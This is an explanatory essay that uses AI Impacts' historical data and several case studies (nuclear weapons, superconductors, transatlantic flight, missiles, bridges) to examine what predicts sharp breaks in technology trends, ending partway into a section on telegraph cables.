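# What predicts when a technology trend breaks sharply

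## Sharp breaks and the historical cases

A discontinuity, or sharp break, in a technology trend is a single advance that raises some metric far above the level that earlier progress implied. The metric may be the longest bridge span, the speed of a message across the Atlantic, or the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries electric current without resistance). Most records rise gradually, but a few have jumped by an amount that would have taken a century or more at the old pace. Forecasters want to know whether anything distinguishes those cases beforehand. The usual candidates are a new physical mechanism, a capability that has no value until it passes some minimum, a metric that few people were trying to improve, low earlier spending, and few competitors.

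The main evidence comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about artificial intelligence. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo collected data on trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and measured how large each jump was.

### Sizing a break

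AI Impacts measures a break in years of earlier progress, and gives this example. Five years ago a metric stood at 600 units, and it had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have actually gone by, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Put another way, the old trend would have brought the metric to 610 by now and would have needed another 95 years to reach 800. For any trend that rises in a straight line:

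discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ (progress per year) − (years since the last value)

For a trend that grows by a constant percentage each year, the logarithms of the values take the place of the values themselves.

Because the formula subtracts the elapsed years, a metric that does not change for a century and then jumps to exactly where its past trend would have put it scores zero. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out this rule and the group's other conventions. The researchers pick the stretch of history that seems relevant, take the average rate between its first and last points rather than fitting a line through all the points, and decide by judgement whether the curve looks straight or exponential.

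The size of a break can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the past trend. In 1987 a ceramic with the formula YBa2Cu3O7 raised the highest superconducting temperature from 35 to 93 kelvin. Over the previous 75 years, the record had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the 58-kelvin gain would have taken 141 years. It took one year, so the break is 140 years. An exponential curve fitted to the same points gives a break of about 34 years.

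A break of 10 to 100 years is moderate and one of at least 100 years is large. When a trend is very slow, though, even a trivial gain can equal many years of progress. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral was about 2 metres taller than any other freestanding structure of its day, and this counts as a 138-year break because the trend goes back to prehistory. A researcher therefore also judged whether each new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend, and breaks that did are called robust. Beauvais did not meet this test, nor did most jumps in trends with few, scattered or noisy points.

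The group acknowledges that its robustness test is subjective. Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that further checking might well change the list of large robust events by one or two entries, but that she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

### The ten events

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more across 20 of the trends. Only 63 events produced them, since one event can break several related metrics. Of the 88, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Ten events produced those 14. The Pyramid of Djoser broke three height trends, and the steamship Great Eastern and the first non-stop transatlantic flight broke two trends each.

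| Event | Date | Metric | Record before and after | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 metres | about 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size (tonnage and displacement) | about 3,850 to 22,990 tons | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 14 to 455 knots | 2,085 |
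| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Same | 455 to about 35,000 knots | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 17 to 42 kilometres | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers, and of military payloads, across the Atlantic | 26 to 106 knots | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 1,850 to 3,500 feet | about 130 |
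| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight, relative to TNT | 1.85 to about 4,500 | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 288 to about 10,000 knots | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 35 to 93 kelvin | 140 |

No long data series exists for the largest ships of all kinds, so the researchers compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships, which had been close to the overall record shortly before. Grace gives the altitude record before the Paris Gun as about one mile, but balloons had passed 7 kilometres by 1803, and the figure of 227 years is based on an earlier record of 17 kilometres.

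The size of a break often depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. Five of the ten events count as large rather than moderate only if the earlier trend is taken to be a straight line. Exponential curves through the same data points would put the Paris Gun about 60 years ahead of trend, the George Washington Bridge 54, the missile 30, YBa2Cu3O7 34 and the 1866 cable 12. The Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early if the trend is a hyperbola, which shoots up towards infinity at a finite date and fits the accelerating growth in warship sizes. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead on an exponential and nearly four million on a straight line. All ten events stay at least ten years ahead of trend on any of these curves, so it is fairly safe to treat them as breaks, but much less safe to rely on the distinction between large and moderate.

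AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) adds five robust but moderate discontinuities to these ten: the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), metal pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009).

AI Impacts found at least one large robust break in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), though the average trend had only about one per thousand years of data. These breaks accounted for 14% of the average trend's total progress.

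### The trends that did not break

A condition that predicts breaks should be absent or less common in trends that didn't break. Those trends therefore matter as much as the ten events, but they get far less attention. Of the 38 trends, 16 had a robust break of some size and 22 did not.

Several of these trends were clearly smooth. Particle accelerators improved steadily on all three measures that AI Impacts tried, including particle energy. So did long-distance communication from 1840 to 2015, measured as the amount of data a link can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it, and the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. The rating of the best chess program followed its trend so closely between 1984 and 2018 that, as Grace remarks, a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. US syphilis deaths fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but they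 fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using the drug widely, and they were never ten years ahead of trend.

Other trends showed apparent jumps that did not pass the test of robustness. Argon flashes in 1943 were about 1,000 years ahead of the trend in the intensity of artificial light, but that trend was based on four earlier data points. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker per day, though the data are poor and two obscure earlier gins appear to have made much bigger jumps. The number of books produced per century rose sharply after the printing press, but it had risen about as sharply in some earlier centuries. Two experiments in the 1990s that slowed light inside a material were 22 and 37 years ahead of a short and unclear trend. Growth in the land speed record rose abruptly from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a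 year when jet-propelled cars arrived, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

For the rest, the evidence is too thin to show much either way. The researchers could find no clear break in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, the price of books, the cost and effectiveness of syphilis treatment, or the firing rate of guns. AlexNet, the neural network celebrated for its advance in labelling images in 2012, could be compared with results from only two earlier years of the contest it entered. Grace counts seven trends for which the team could do little more than check whether one particular development looked abrupt. It found no discontinuity in any of them, which is weak evidence that none occurred. Excluding those seven reduces the comparison group from 22 trends to about 15.

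### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wanted to estimate how common sharp breaks are among technologies in general. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, reasoning that the editors had not been thinking about discontinuities when they wrote them. The list includes aviation, radar, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. He read about the history of each, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged for himself whether progress had ever jumped and how far, without requiring a numerical series.

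He judged that 19 of the 50 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the breaks big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA.

His notes give varied causes for these and the smaller cases. He credits the Wright brothers' method, because they tested some 200 wing designs in a wind tunnel and found errors in the calculations they had inherited. He attributes radar's progress to heavy, parallel state funding in wartime. Mechanised production mattered for glass, where a bottle machine of 1905 cut the cost of a gross from $1.80 to about 11 cents. Radio became far cheaper when transistors, which came from another field, replaced vacuum tubes. Printing is unusual because the same idea had different results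 depending on the script. Movable type in East Asia could require more than 200,000 pieces for Chinese characters, and it succeeded much faster with a small alphabet. Of the candidate predictors, a burst of money and a new mechanism are easy to find in his notes. Thresholds and neglected metrics are harder to find, perhaps because a reader of general histories would not be looking at particular metrics.

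Eight of Sempere's 50 technologies overlap with areas in the 38-trend study, which allows a partial check on the judgments he made by eye. He had marked seven of the eight as plausible big breaks, and the measured data confirmed three. He expected a shortfall like this, and guessed that closer study would find a third of his 12 big breaks to be both large and robust, or 4 of the 50 technologies (8%). But he also thought that requiring robustness excludes real breaks whose data are ambiguous, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

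When he sorted his 50 headings by breadth, big breaks were equally common among the broad and narrow ones, at 24% each, though moderate breaks were more common among the broad ones. This partly answers the objection that broad headings such as robotics contain many technologies and so have more chances to include a jump. His sample is better than the 38 trends for estimating how often technologies jump, but worse for explaining why, because one person judged both whether a break had happened and what had caused it from the same short reading.

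### What a test of a predictor requires

Finding a condition in all ten events would prove very little by itself. If some condition held in all 12 trends with a large robust break, but also in 20 of the other 26, knowing that it held would raise the chance of a break only from 32% to 38%. To tell whether a condition predicts breaks, we need to compare how often they occur with it and without it, which means also checking for the condition in trends that had no such break.

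Predicting which metrics break is different from predicting when they break. Permanent features of a metric can help only with the first. Ship size has always measured the size of an object, which might help explain why it jumped and particle energy did not, but can't explain why the jump came in 1858 rather than 1750. Conditions that change over time, such as a new mechanism or a burst of spending, can in principle help with both. Testing whether they predict timing means comparing different years of the same trend, and counting the times when the condition arrived but the trend continued. For example, optical fibre replaced copper in transatlantic cables after 1980, and total capacity stayed on trend. Even with a good predictor of timing, a break in any given year would be unlikely. Large robust breaks occur about once per thousand years of trend, so a condition that made one ten times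 as likely would raise the yearly chance to roughly 1%.

The formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, so the same physical gain counts as more years of progress where progress had been slow. For that reason alone, any condition associated with slow progress, such as neglect or low spending, will seem to predict large breaks to some extent. The ten events are also not independent. Four of them involve speeds across the Atlantic, and the Great Eastern, itself one of the ten, laid the 1866 cable.

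AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggested cases through questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. It pursued those that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data, so the 32% is something like an upper limit for technology trends in general. Selection can also distort comparisons between kinds of trend. Grace points out that if outsiders recognise breaks more easily in one kind than in another, the first kind will look more prone to breaks even when the true rates are equal.

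Most of the hypotheses came after the data. Grace ended her account with questions that the cases had suggested but the team had not yet checked, including whether effort aimed directly at a metric keeps it smooth, whether thresholds are a common source of jumps, and how often a new kind of thing causes them. The cases that prompted a hypothesis will tend to fit it, so trends the team had not seen when it wrote those questions are a fairer test.

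## New physical mechanisms

Physics limits the range of performance that any method can achieve. Chemical explosives all work by rearranging the bonds between atoms, so even the best release only a few megajoules per kilogram. Better recipes can move them towards the top of that range but not far beyond it. A device that works on a different principle has its own range. If that range is much higher, even a crude first model may beat all its predecessors, and the metric jumps.

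A new physical mechanism can break a trend sharply only if the scales of the old and new mechanisms are far apart and the first working version starts well beyond the old record. If the new mechanism could in principle beat the old record by a factor of R, and the first device achieves a fraction f of what the mechanism allows, that device performs at R × f times the old record. Even a huge R therefore produces no sharp break if f is small enough.

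In practice f is usually small. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. He presents this as an impression from years of case studies, not a statistical finding.

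### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) attributes the jump to a gap in the physics and to the difficulty of building a weak nuclear bomb.

Grace's table has no entries between compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel listed, at 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the decay of tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen), the lowest nuclear entry, at about 580,000. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and uranium used up completely in a reactor gives about 80 million. The gap exists because chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force, while nuclear reactions draw on the much stronger force that holds atomic nuclei together.

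Uranium therefore holds about 17.5 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. The bombs of 1945 achieved only about 1/3,900 of that advantage, partly because the calculation includes the weight of the whole bomb and not just its explosive. But R was so large that a very small f was enough to break the trend. Even if the bombs had released only a thousandth of the energy they did, they would still have more than doubled the old record.

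Grace also points to critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In the reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, which split more atoms. If there is too little material, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. To make a bomb weaker for its weight, a designer would have to use less material, make the bomb smaller or contain it less well, all of which let more neutrons escape. Grace concludes that people could have known about fission for centuries, and spent a little on it every year, without ever building a nuclear weapon only slightly better than TNT.

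Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, objected in a comment that nuclear explosions can be almost arbitrarily small. A bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium tends to "fizzle", meaning that the chain reaction starts too early and blows the bomb apart before it has released much energy. The yield is then below a kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT). The American Davy Crockett nuclear weapon had a yield of only 10 tons. He suggested that such small weapons might not have preceded the bombs of 1945 because a full bomb was easy enough to make, because uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, or because the military had no use for a small one.

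The reply to Gwern was that Grace meant explosive power per kilogram, not total yield, and small bombs still do well on that metric. A Davy Crockett, which soldiers could fire from a jeep, would have had to weigh 10 tons to release only as much energy per kilogram as TNT. If a bomb as heavy as the one in AI Impacts' calculation had fizzled at half a kiloton, it would still have released about 110 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT. Another point in the reply was that nobody will build a weak bomb if it costs as much to make as a strong one, so such a bomb might as well be impossible.

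Korzekwa gives more weight to circumstances. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and its materials were extremely scarce, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that without those constraints they would probably have first built at least one test device, which most likely would have been useless as a weapon. If that device had been heavy and inefficient enough, the record might have risen in two or three steps instead of one.

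Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that nobody knew the value of concentrating fissile uranium until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if explosives had improved gradually over that period, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Explosives had been improving by about 0.1% a year, so a bomb only three times as good as the best chemical explosive would have been roughly a thousand years ahead of trend. The gap in energy scale between nuclear and chemical reactions explains most of the jump. Critical mass could have determined whether progress was abrupt or smooth only if people had known about fission for much longer and developed it slowly.

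That gap matters only for metrics that depend closely on energy per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,000 in 1920. The same energy from one more 1946-type bomb cost about $17,000, or about $111,000 if we spread the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by then. The comparison is rough, because the TNT figure covers only the explosive while the nuclear figures cover much more. But it suggests that a new mechanism can produce thousands of years' worth of progress in one metric and leave a closely related one roughly unchanged.

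### Superconductors

The record temperature for superconductivity fits the hypothesis less neatly. Mercury, the first known superconductor, superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin (room temperature is about 295). In 1957 three physicists explained the effect with BCS theory, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs that move without resistance. Physicists thought the theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

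In 1986 researchers found a ceramic, LaBaCuO4, that superconducted at 35 kelvin. It was the first of the cuprates, a family of copper oxides that seem to superconduct by something other than the BCS mechanism. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts this discovery only 26 years ahead of trend, and Grace considers it surprising mainly for theoretical reasons. A year later YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 kelvin, which was 140 years ahead of trend. Another cuprate reached 105 kelvin that same year, and by 1993 the record was above 130 kelvin.

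The first working version of the new mechanism was fairly weak, but a large break still followed. Once one cuprate worked, chemists could swap its ingredients and measure the result within weeks, and the next record-breaker happened to be far better. Grace wonders whether the least surprising cuprate came first for a good reason. She guesses that many unremarkable cuprates exist, and that a substance becomes famous only if it is discovered before more exciting ones. The condition about first versions should therefore be loosened to allow for a break after a weak first version, if one of the next few attempts far exceeds the record before smaller improvements fill the gap.

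The cuprates also raised the rate of progress about fourteenfold, to 5.7 kelvin a year by AI Impacts' figures. This faster trend makes it harder for a later discovery to count as a break.

### Hydrides as a later test

Hydrides, hydrogen-rich compounds that superconduct under enormous pressure, are a useful test because AI Impacts reports no superconducting jumps after 1993. Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* dates the first main record to 2015, when H3S, a compound of hydrogen and sulphur, superconducted at 203 kelvin under 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. The article dates the next main record to 2019, when lanthanum hydride, LaH10, superconducted at 250 to 260 kelvin.

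The evidence for the 2019 superconductivity record in LaH10 is good. Lab Manager's *Scientists Break Record for Highest-Temperature Superconductor* describes the result as about 50 degrees above the previous confirmed record. Two experimental groups have confirmed superconductivity in LaH10, according to *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (2026), and a third has since reproduced it at 248 kelvin.

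That third group has also claimed the first room-temperature superconductor. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) squeezed a lanthanum-scandium alloy with a hydrogen-rich compound to about 260 gigapascals. In 13 runs, they saw superconductivity begin between 271 and 298 kelvin. Resistance fell to zero in two of the pressure cells, and a magnetic field of 9 tesla lowered the transition temperature by about 11 kelvin, as expected for a superconductor. They did not detect the other classic sign, the expulsion of magnetic fields known as the Meissner effect, because their samples were only 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across.

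Sven Friedemann of the University of Bristol, who was not involved, told Physics World that the measurements strongly suggest superconductivity, but that the X-ray data leave some doubt about whether the claimed compound is responsible. The claim is more credible than most in this field, but another laboratory still needs to reproduce the result.

Two earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity should not count as records, because *Nature* retracted both. In March 2023, Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester announced that his team had a superconductor that worked at room temperature and near-normal pressure. *Nature* retracted the paper that November at the request of eight of its 11 authors, who said that it misrepresented the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing, as Conover and Riordon report. The journal had already retracted a claim about a mixture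 of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen, though Science News' *Despite a retraction, a room-temperature superconductor claim isn’t dead yet* describes a later experiment that reproduced part of it.

The record superconducting transition temperature at ordinary pressure stayed at 133 kelvin from 1993 to 2026. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, reports that a University of Houston team has now raised it to 151 kelvin. The team compressed a mercury-based cuprate, cooled it to 4.2 kelvin and suddenly released the pressure, which trapped the material in its high-pressure state. It remains in that state for at least three days at 77 kelvin but deteriorates above 200 kelvin. This too is one team's result, and it comes from a new treatment of a known cuprate rather than a new mechanism.

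The table shows the size of each result under AI Impacts' formula, first using the rate of progress that followed the cuprates and then using the average rate from 1911 to the previous record.

| Result | Record before and after | At 5.7 kelvin a year | At the average rate since 1911 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3S, 2015 | 133 to 203 kelvin | 10 years behind | 23 years ahead | Confirmed |
| LaH10, 2019 | 203 to 250 kelvin | 4 years ahead | 21 years ahead | Replicated |
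| Lanthanum–scandium hydride, 2025 | 250 to 298 kelvin | 2 years ahead | 15 years ahead | One group |
| Mercury cuprate at ordinary pressure, 2026 | 133 to 151 kelvin | 30 years behind | 22 years behind | One group |

None of these is a large discontinuity on either baseline. The H3S result falls to less than ten years ahead, even at the slower rate, if the earlier record includes the 164 kelvin that the mercury cuprate reaches at 31 gigapascals. The formula subtracts elapsed years, so even a genuine room-temperature superconductor at normal pressure in 2023 would have scored about zero at 5.7 kelvin a year, though it would have been one of the most important discoveries of the century.

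The hydrides also raise doubts about what counts as a new mechanism. Song and colleagues class them as conventional superconductors, the kind that BCS theory describes. Physicists had long proposed hydrogen as a high-temperature superconductor because it is the lightest element, so its atoms vibrate fast and interact strongly with electrons. The old mechanism could therefore work far above 30 kelvin. That supposed limit came from how people interpreted the theory, and a forecaster who relied on it would have underestimated conventional superconductors.

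### New mechanisms that brought no jump

New mechanisms do not usually cause breaks, or the history of technology would contain far more of them. Grace herself gives jet cars as a counterexample. A jet engine can push a car much faster than a piston engine can drive it, but the first jet cars to take the land speed record were only a little faster than the cars they beat. After that the record climbed much more steeply. She suggests that people may introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all, before it works well. A jet has no minimum useful speed, so a weak first version is possible. AI Impacts also counts 24 years of stalled progress from 1939, so the early jet cars had to make up for lost progress before they could beat the earlier trend.

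The laser far surpassed other light sources in the long run, but other sources had already raised the record for light intensity before it arrived in 1960. During the Second World War, arc lamps in searchlights produced light more intense than concentrated sunlight, and the Manhattan Project then beat them with argon flashes, bursts of light made by setting off explosives in argon gas. According to Korzekwa, the highest intensity available doubled about every 10 years between 1800 and 1945, but after the laser it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Intensity grew about a billion times over that later period, rather than in a single leap.

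Optical fibre also seems to have sped up progress in long-distance links, whose performance doubled every six years before fibre and every two years afterwards. Korzekwa is unsure how much of the change fibre caused, because a single accelerating curve fits the whole 150-year record.

William Nordhaus's 2007 data on computing power per dollar show practically no change in the rate of progress around 1959, when the first MOSFET, the kind of transistor used in modern chips, appeared. Sempere named the MOSFET as the probable source of the transistor's big trend break, but early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced, and their size advantage took decades to develop.

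Penicillin was a new way to kill bacteria, but it arrived when treatment was already improving quickly and doctors had other new drugs against infection, including one called the "magic bullet". Disagreement about penicillin's chemistry and medical value delayed its development by about ten years, and the first purification apparatus did not produce enough to save the first patient. The idea may have been a sudden advance, but the number of patients it could help grew with production.

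In these cases, the first version was weak, a rival had already raised the record, or the benefit depended on slow work such as manufacturing. The new mechanism often sped up progress but seldom caused a break by itself.

Grace roughly estimated from a list of major advances in basic science that about 70 in the twentieth century, including penicillin, were as important as nuclear fission or the cuprates. Only fission and the cuprates, about 3% of the 70, led directly to large robust breaks in the trends that AI Impacts studied. The true rate for new mechanisms is probably higher, because many of the 70, such as a better understanding of pulsars, gave nobody a new capability, and AI Impacts did not check most of the others for breaks. Other events among the ten that caused large robust breaks, including the first transatlantic telegraph, flight and missile, also relied on a different physical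 principle from their predecessors, but the need to span an ocean contributed a lot to those jumps.

### The George Washington Bridge

The George Washington Bridge is a borderline case. Its main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record, but it used the same materials and physics as other suspension bridges. Long suspension bridges normally had deep trusses to stiffen the roadway. A new theory of bridge design implied that a long bridge could do without them, so the engineers left them out and made the deck much thinner for its length.

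The theory changed what engineers believed they could build, much as the discovery of the cuprates changed what physicists believed about superconductors. But unlike nuclear energy, a design theory has no natural scale, so it permits longer spans without determining how long the next one will be. The length of the next span depended on the width of the Hudson River and on how badly people wanted to cross it. By 2016 this was the busiest motor-vehicle bridge in the world, so the crossing was probably worth an unusual amount of money. The case is therefore weak evidence that new physics causes breaks, and somewhat better evidence that a mistaken belief about limits can hold a metric back until someone corrects the belief.

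### How far new physics overrides the historical record

If new mechanisms rarely cause breaks but nuclear energy caused a huge one, it is unclear how much a forecaster should rely on history when a new mechanism comes along. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, argued about this in 2021 in a longer discussion of AI forecasting.

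Bensinger imagined an alien announcing in 1800 that totally new physics would one day allow bombs that can level a city. He thought the history of ships and buildings would be almost irrelevant to estimating the chance that such a bomb would destroy the Earth, because that depends on how the bomb works. He argued that even a little very uncertain reasoning about the physics would be more useful than a long list of other inventions.

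Shah preferred to start from the list. If one technology in 20 had turned out to have some extreme effect, he would start with a probability of about 5% and adjust it as he learned more. He gave the example of hearing that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton in her house. You could reasonably doubt it at first, doubt it less after hearing that she loves Halloween, and believe it once you saw the skeleton. "Entirely new physics" was enough to move him away from 5%, and he agreed that it made historical comparisons harder to use. But he would still use them, because unknown factors might make sudden effects rare even when the physics is new.

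Richard Ngo, another participant, added that history is evidence about people as well as physics, and that it may show how rare great insights are or how often people overestimate new inventions. Bensinger answered that neither fact would help anyone calculate the power of a nuclear explosion.

By the end, Shah and Bensinger nearly agreed about bombs. Their main remaining disagreement was whether human-level AI would involve anything comparable to new physics. Shah guessed that it would not, and saw no reason to think the human brain was a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. Bensinger was less willing to assume that human-level AI would simply be existing AI on a larger scale.

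For technology trends, the two approaches seem to suit different stages. Before anyone has identified a mechanism, its effect can't be calculated from physics, and the best guide is how rarely past discoveries led to a jump. Once the mechanism is known, its scale can matter much more than the trend. Scientists on the Manhattan Project disagreed widely about how powerful their bomb would be, and some expected it to fail completely. But even if their estimates had been a hundred times too high, a working bomb would still have been about 45 times as powerful as TNT for its weight.

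The hydrides also support Bensinger's side. Song and colleagues calculated that their compound would superconduct at 296 kelvin under 250 gigapascals before they made it, then measured superconductivity at 298 kelvin under 260 gigapascals. Extrapolating the record could not have produced such a specific prediction. But physical reasoning can also mislead. In 1985, a forecaster who trusted the supposed 30-kelvin limit would have ruled out the first cuprate, even though the slow historical trend would have taken the record past 30 kelvin by about 2000.

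## Capabilities that count only above a threshold

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but the trend in speed records for crossing the Atlantic did not break until 1919, when an aircraft first set one. Aircraft had been getting faster for those 16 years, but this did not affect the record because none could fly far enough to cross.

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic only counts vehicles with enough range to make the trip. Grace suggests that a requirement like this can turn steady progress into a jump. A technology that falls short of the requirement doesn't affect the record, however quickly it improves, so when it qualifies, years of progress show up in the record at once.

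### Two trends and an entry requirement

Suppose that ships and aircraft start out equally fast. Ships then get 1% faster every year and aircraft 10%, but for 16 years aircraft lack the range to cross the ocean. When they enter, the jump in the record equals the ratio of the two speeds:

jump at entry = aircraft speed ÷ ship speed = (1.10 ÷ 1.01)^16 ≈ 3.9

To express this in years of ship progress, we work out how long ships would take to become 3.9 times as fast at 1% a year:

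years of progress = ln 3.9 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 137

Neither ships nor aircraft ever improved in a sudden jump. If aircraft had been able to make the crossing from the start, they would have set a new record every year, and each record would have added less than ten years' worth of ship progress. The trend would have curved upwards without a sharp break.

The size of the jump depends on where the rival starts, how much faster it improves, and how long it improves before entering. If aircraft had started at half the speed of ships, they would have entered at about twice the speed of ships, a jump equal to 68 years of progress at the earlier rate. If they had started at the same speed as ships and waited ten more years, they would have entered about nine times as fast, a jump of 223 years. If they had started at the same speed but improved at only 1% a year, there would have been no jump however long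 they waited.

### The first non-stop flight

The real case resembles the invented one. Grace gives the Wright Flyer's top speed as about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ship trend. Even this estimate is generous, because it compares an aircraft's top speed with a ship's average over thousands of miles. But the first aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles.

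In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about 4.1 times the ocean liner record of 26 knots.

That is close to the 3.9 in the example, yet AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of trend rather than the example's 137, mostly because it treats the earlier trend as a straight line. The liner record rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, or about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate a gain of 80 knots takes 361 years, and the formula then subtracts the ten years since the last liner record. An exponential curve through the same two points rises by about 1.3% a year and puts the flight about 101 years ahead. This is less than 137 because real liners improved faster than the ships in the example and because of the ten-year deduction.

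Airspeed records, which have no entry requirement, provide the best evidence for the threshold explanation. AI Impacts found only one break of more than ten years in those records between 1903 and 1976, and it came in 1956. Aircraft as a whole didn't suddenly get faster in 1919, the year of the Atlantic jump. AI Impacts reasonably links that jump to a fundamental change in the means of crossing, but the change alone can't explain why the jump came 16 years after the first flight.

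The range requirement was not absolute, because an aircraft could stop along the way. Grace notes that another aircraft had crossed the Atlantic in several hops a few weeks earlier. Its longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole trip took more than ten days, about twice as long as the fastest liner took. If crews had learned to make short stops before anyone could fly the whole way, the record might have risen in smaller steps.

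### Why a missile has to be fast

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The record speed for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic rose from 288 knots to about 10,000. By Grace's rough calculation, the minimum travel time between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

A slow aircraft can cross an ocean if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile has no such option, because it coasts for most of its flight like a thrown stone, and the distance it covers depends on its speed when the engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile needs the least launch speed for a given distance when it leaves at 45 degrees. Its horizontal speed is then

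horizontal speed = √(g × distance ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 1,600 miles, or about 2,600 kilometres, this comes to about 3,600 metres a second, or roughly 7,000 knots. The launch speed has to be higher still, about 9,800 knots, because part of the motion is upwards. A missile on a steeper path would cross more slowly, but it would need an even higher launch speed, so a missile that can only just make the distance has to travel at about 7,000 knots.

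Rockets therefore couldn't enter this metric at a modest speed. To be less than a century ahead of trend, the R-7 would have had to cross the Atlantic at under 2,314 knots, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*. At that speed, it would have landed less than 300 kilometres away. AI Impacts is unsure how fast the R-7 flew, but this makes little difference to the result. The age of the 288-knot record, set by a Lockheed Constellation in 1945, also makes little difference, because even if an unrecorded jet had since crossed at 500 knots, the missile would have been 20 times as fast.

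Grace adds that a jump was not inevitable. If aircraft had reached several thousand knots first, or rockets had developed much more slowly, the first missiles might have roughly matched the existing speed record. Physics sets a minimum speed for missiles, but the jump also depends on how fast other craft already are when missiles arrive.

The missile also shows that a larger jump in speed can represent fewer years of progress. It was about 35 times as fast as the previous Atlantic record, while the 1919 flight was four times as fast as the record before it. But measured against exponential trends, the missile was 30 years ahead and the flight was 101 years ahead. The missile's lead was smaller in years because aircraft had been raising the record quickly, by about 9% a year between 1937 and 1945.

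### The telegraph cables

Telegraphs already worked on land and across narrower waters when promoters turned to the Atlantic. Widdicombe (2025) describes a cable for Cabot Strait, off Newfoundland, that took workers 15 hours to haul off a boat in 1856 and later became the first link in the transatlantic system. An ocean cable carries no messages unless it reaches the far shore unbroken and delivers a signal that someone there can read.

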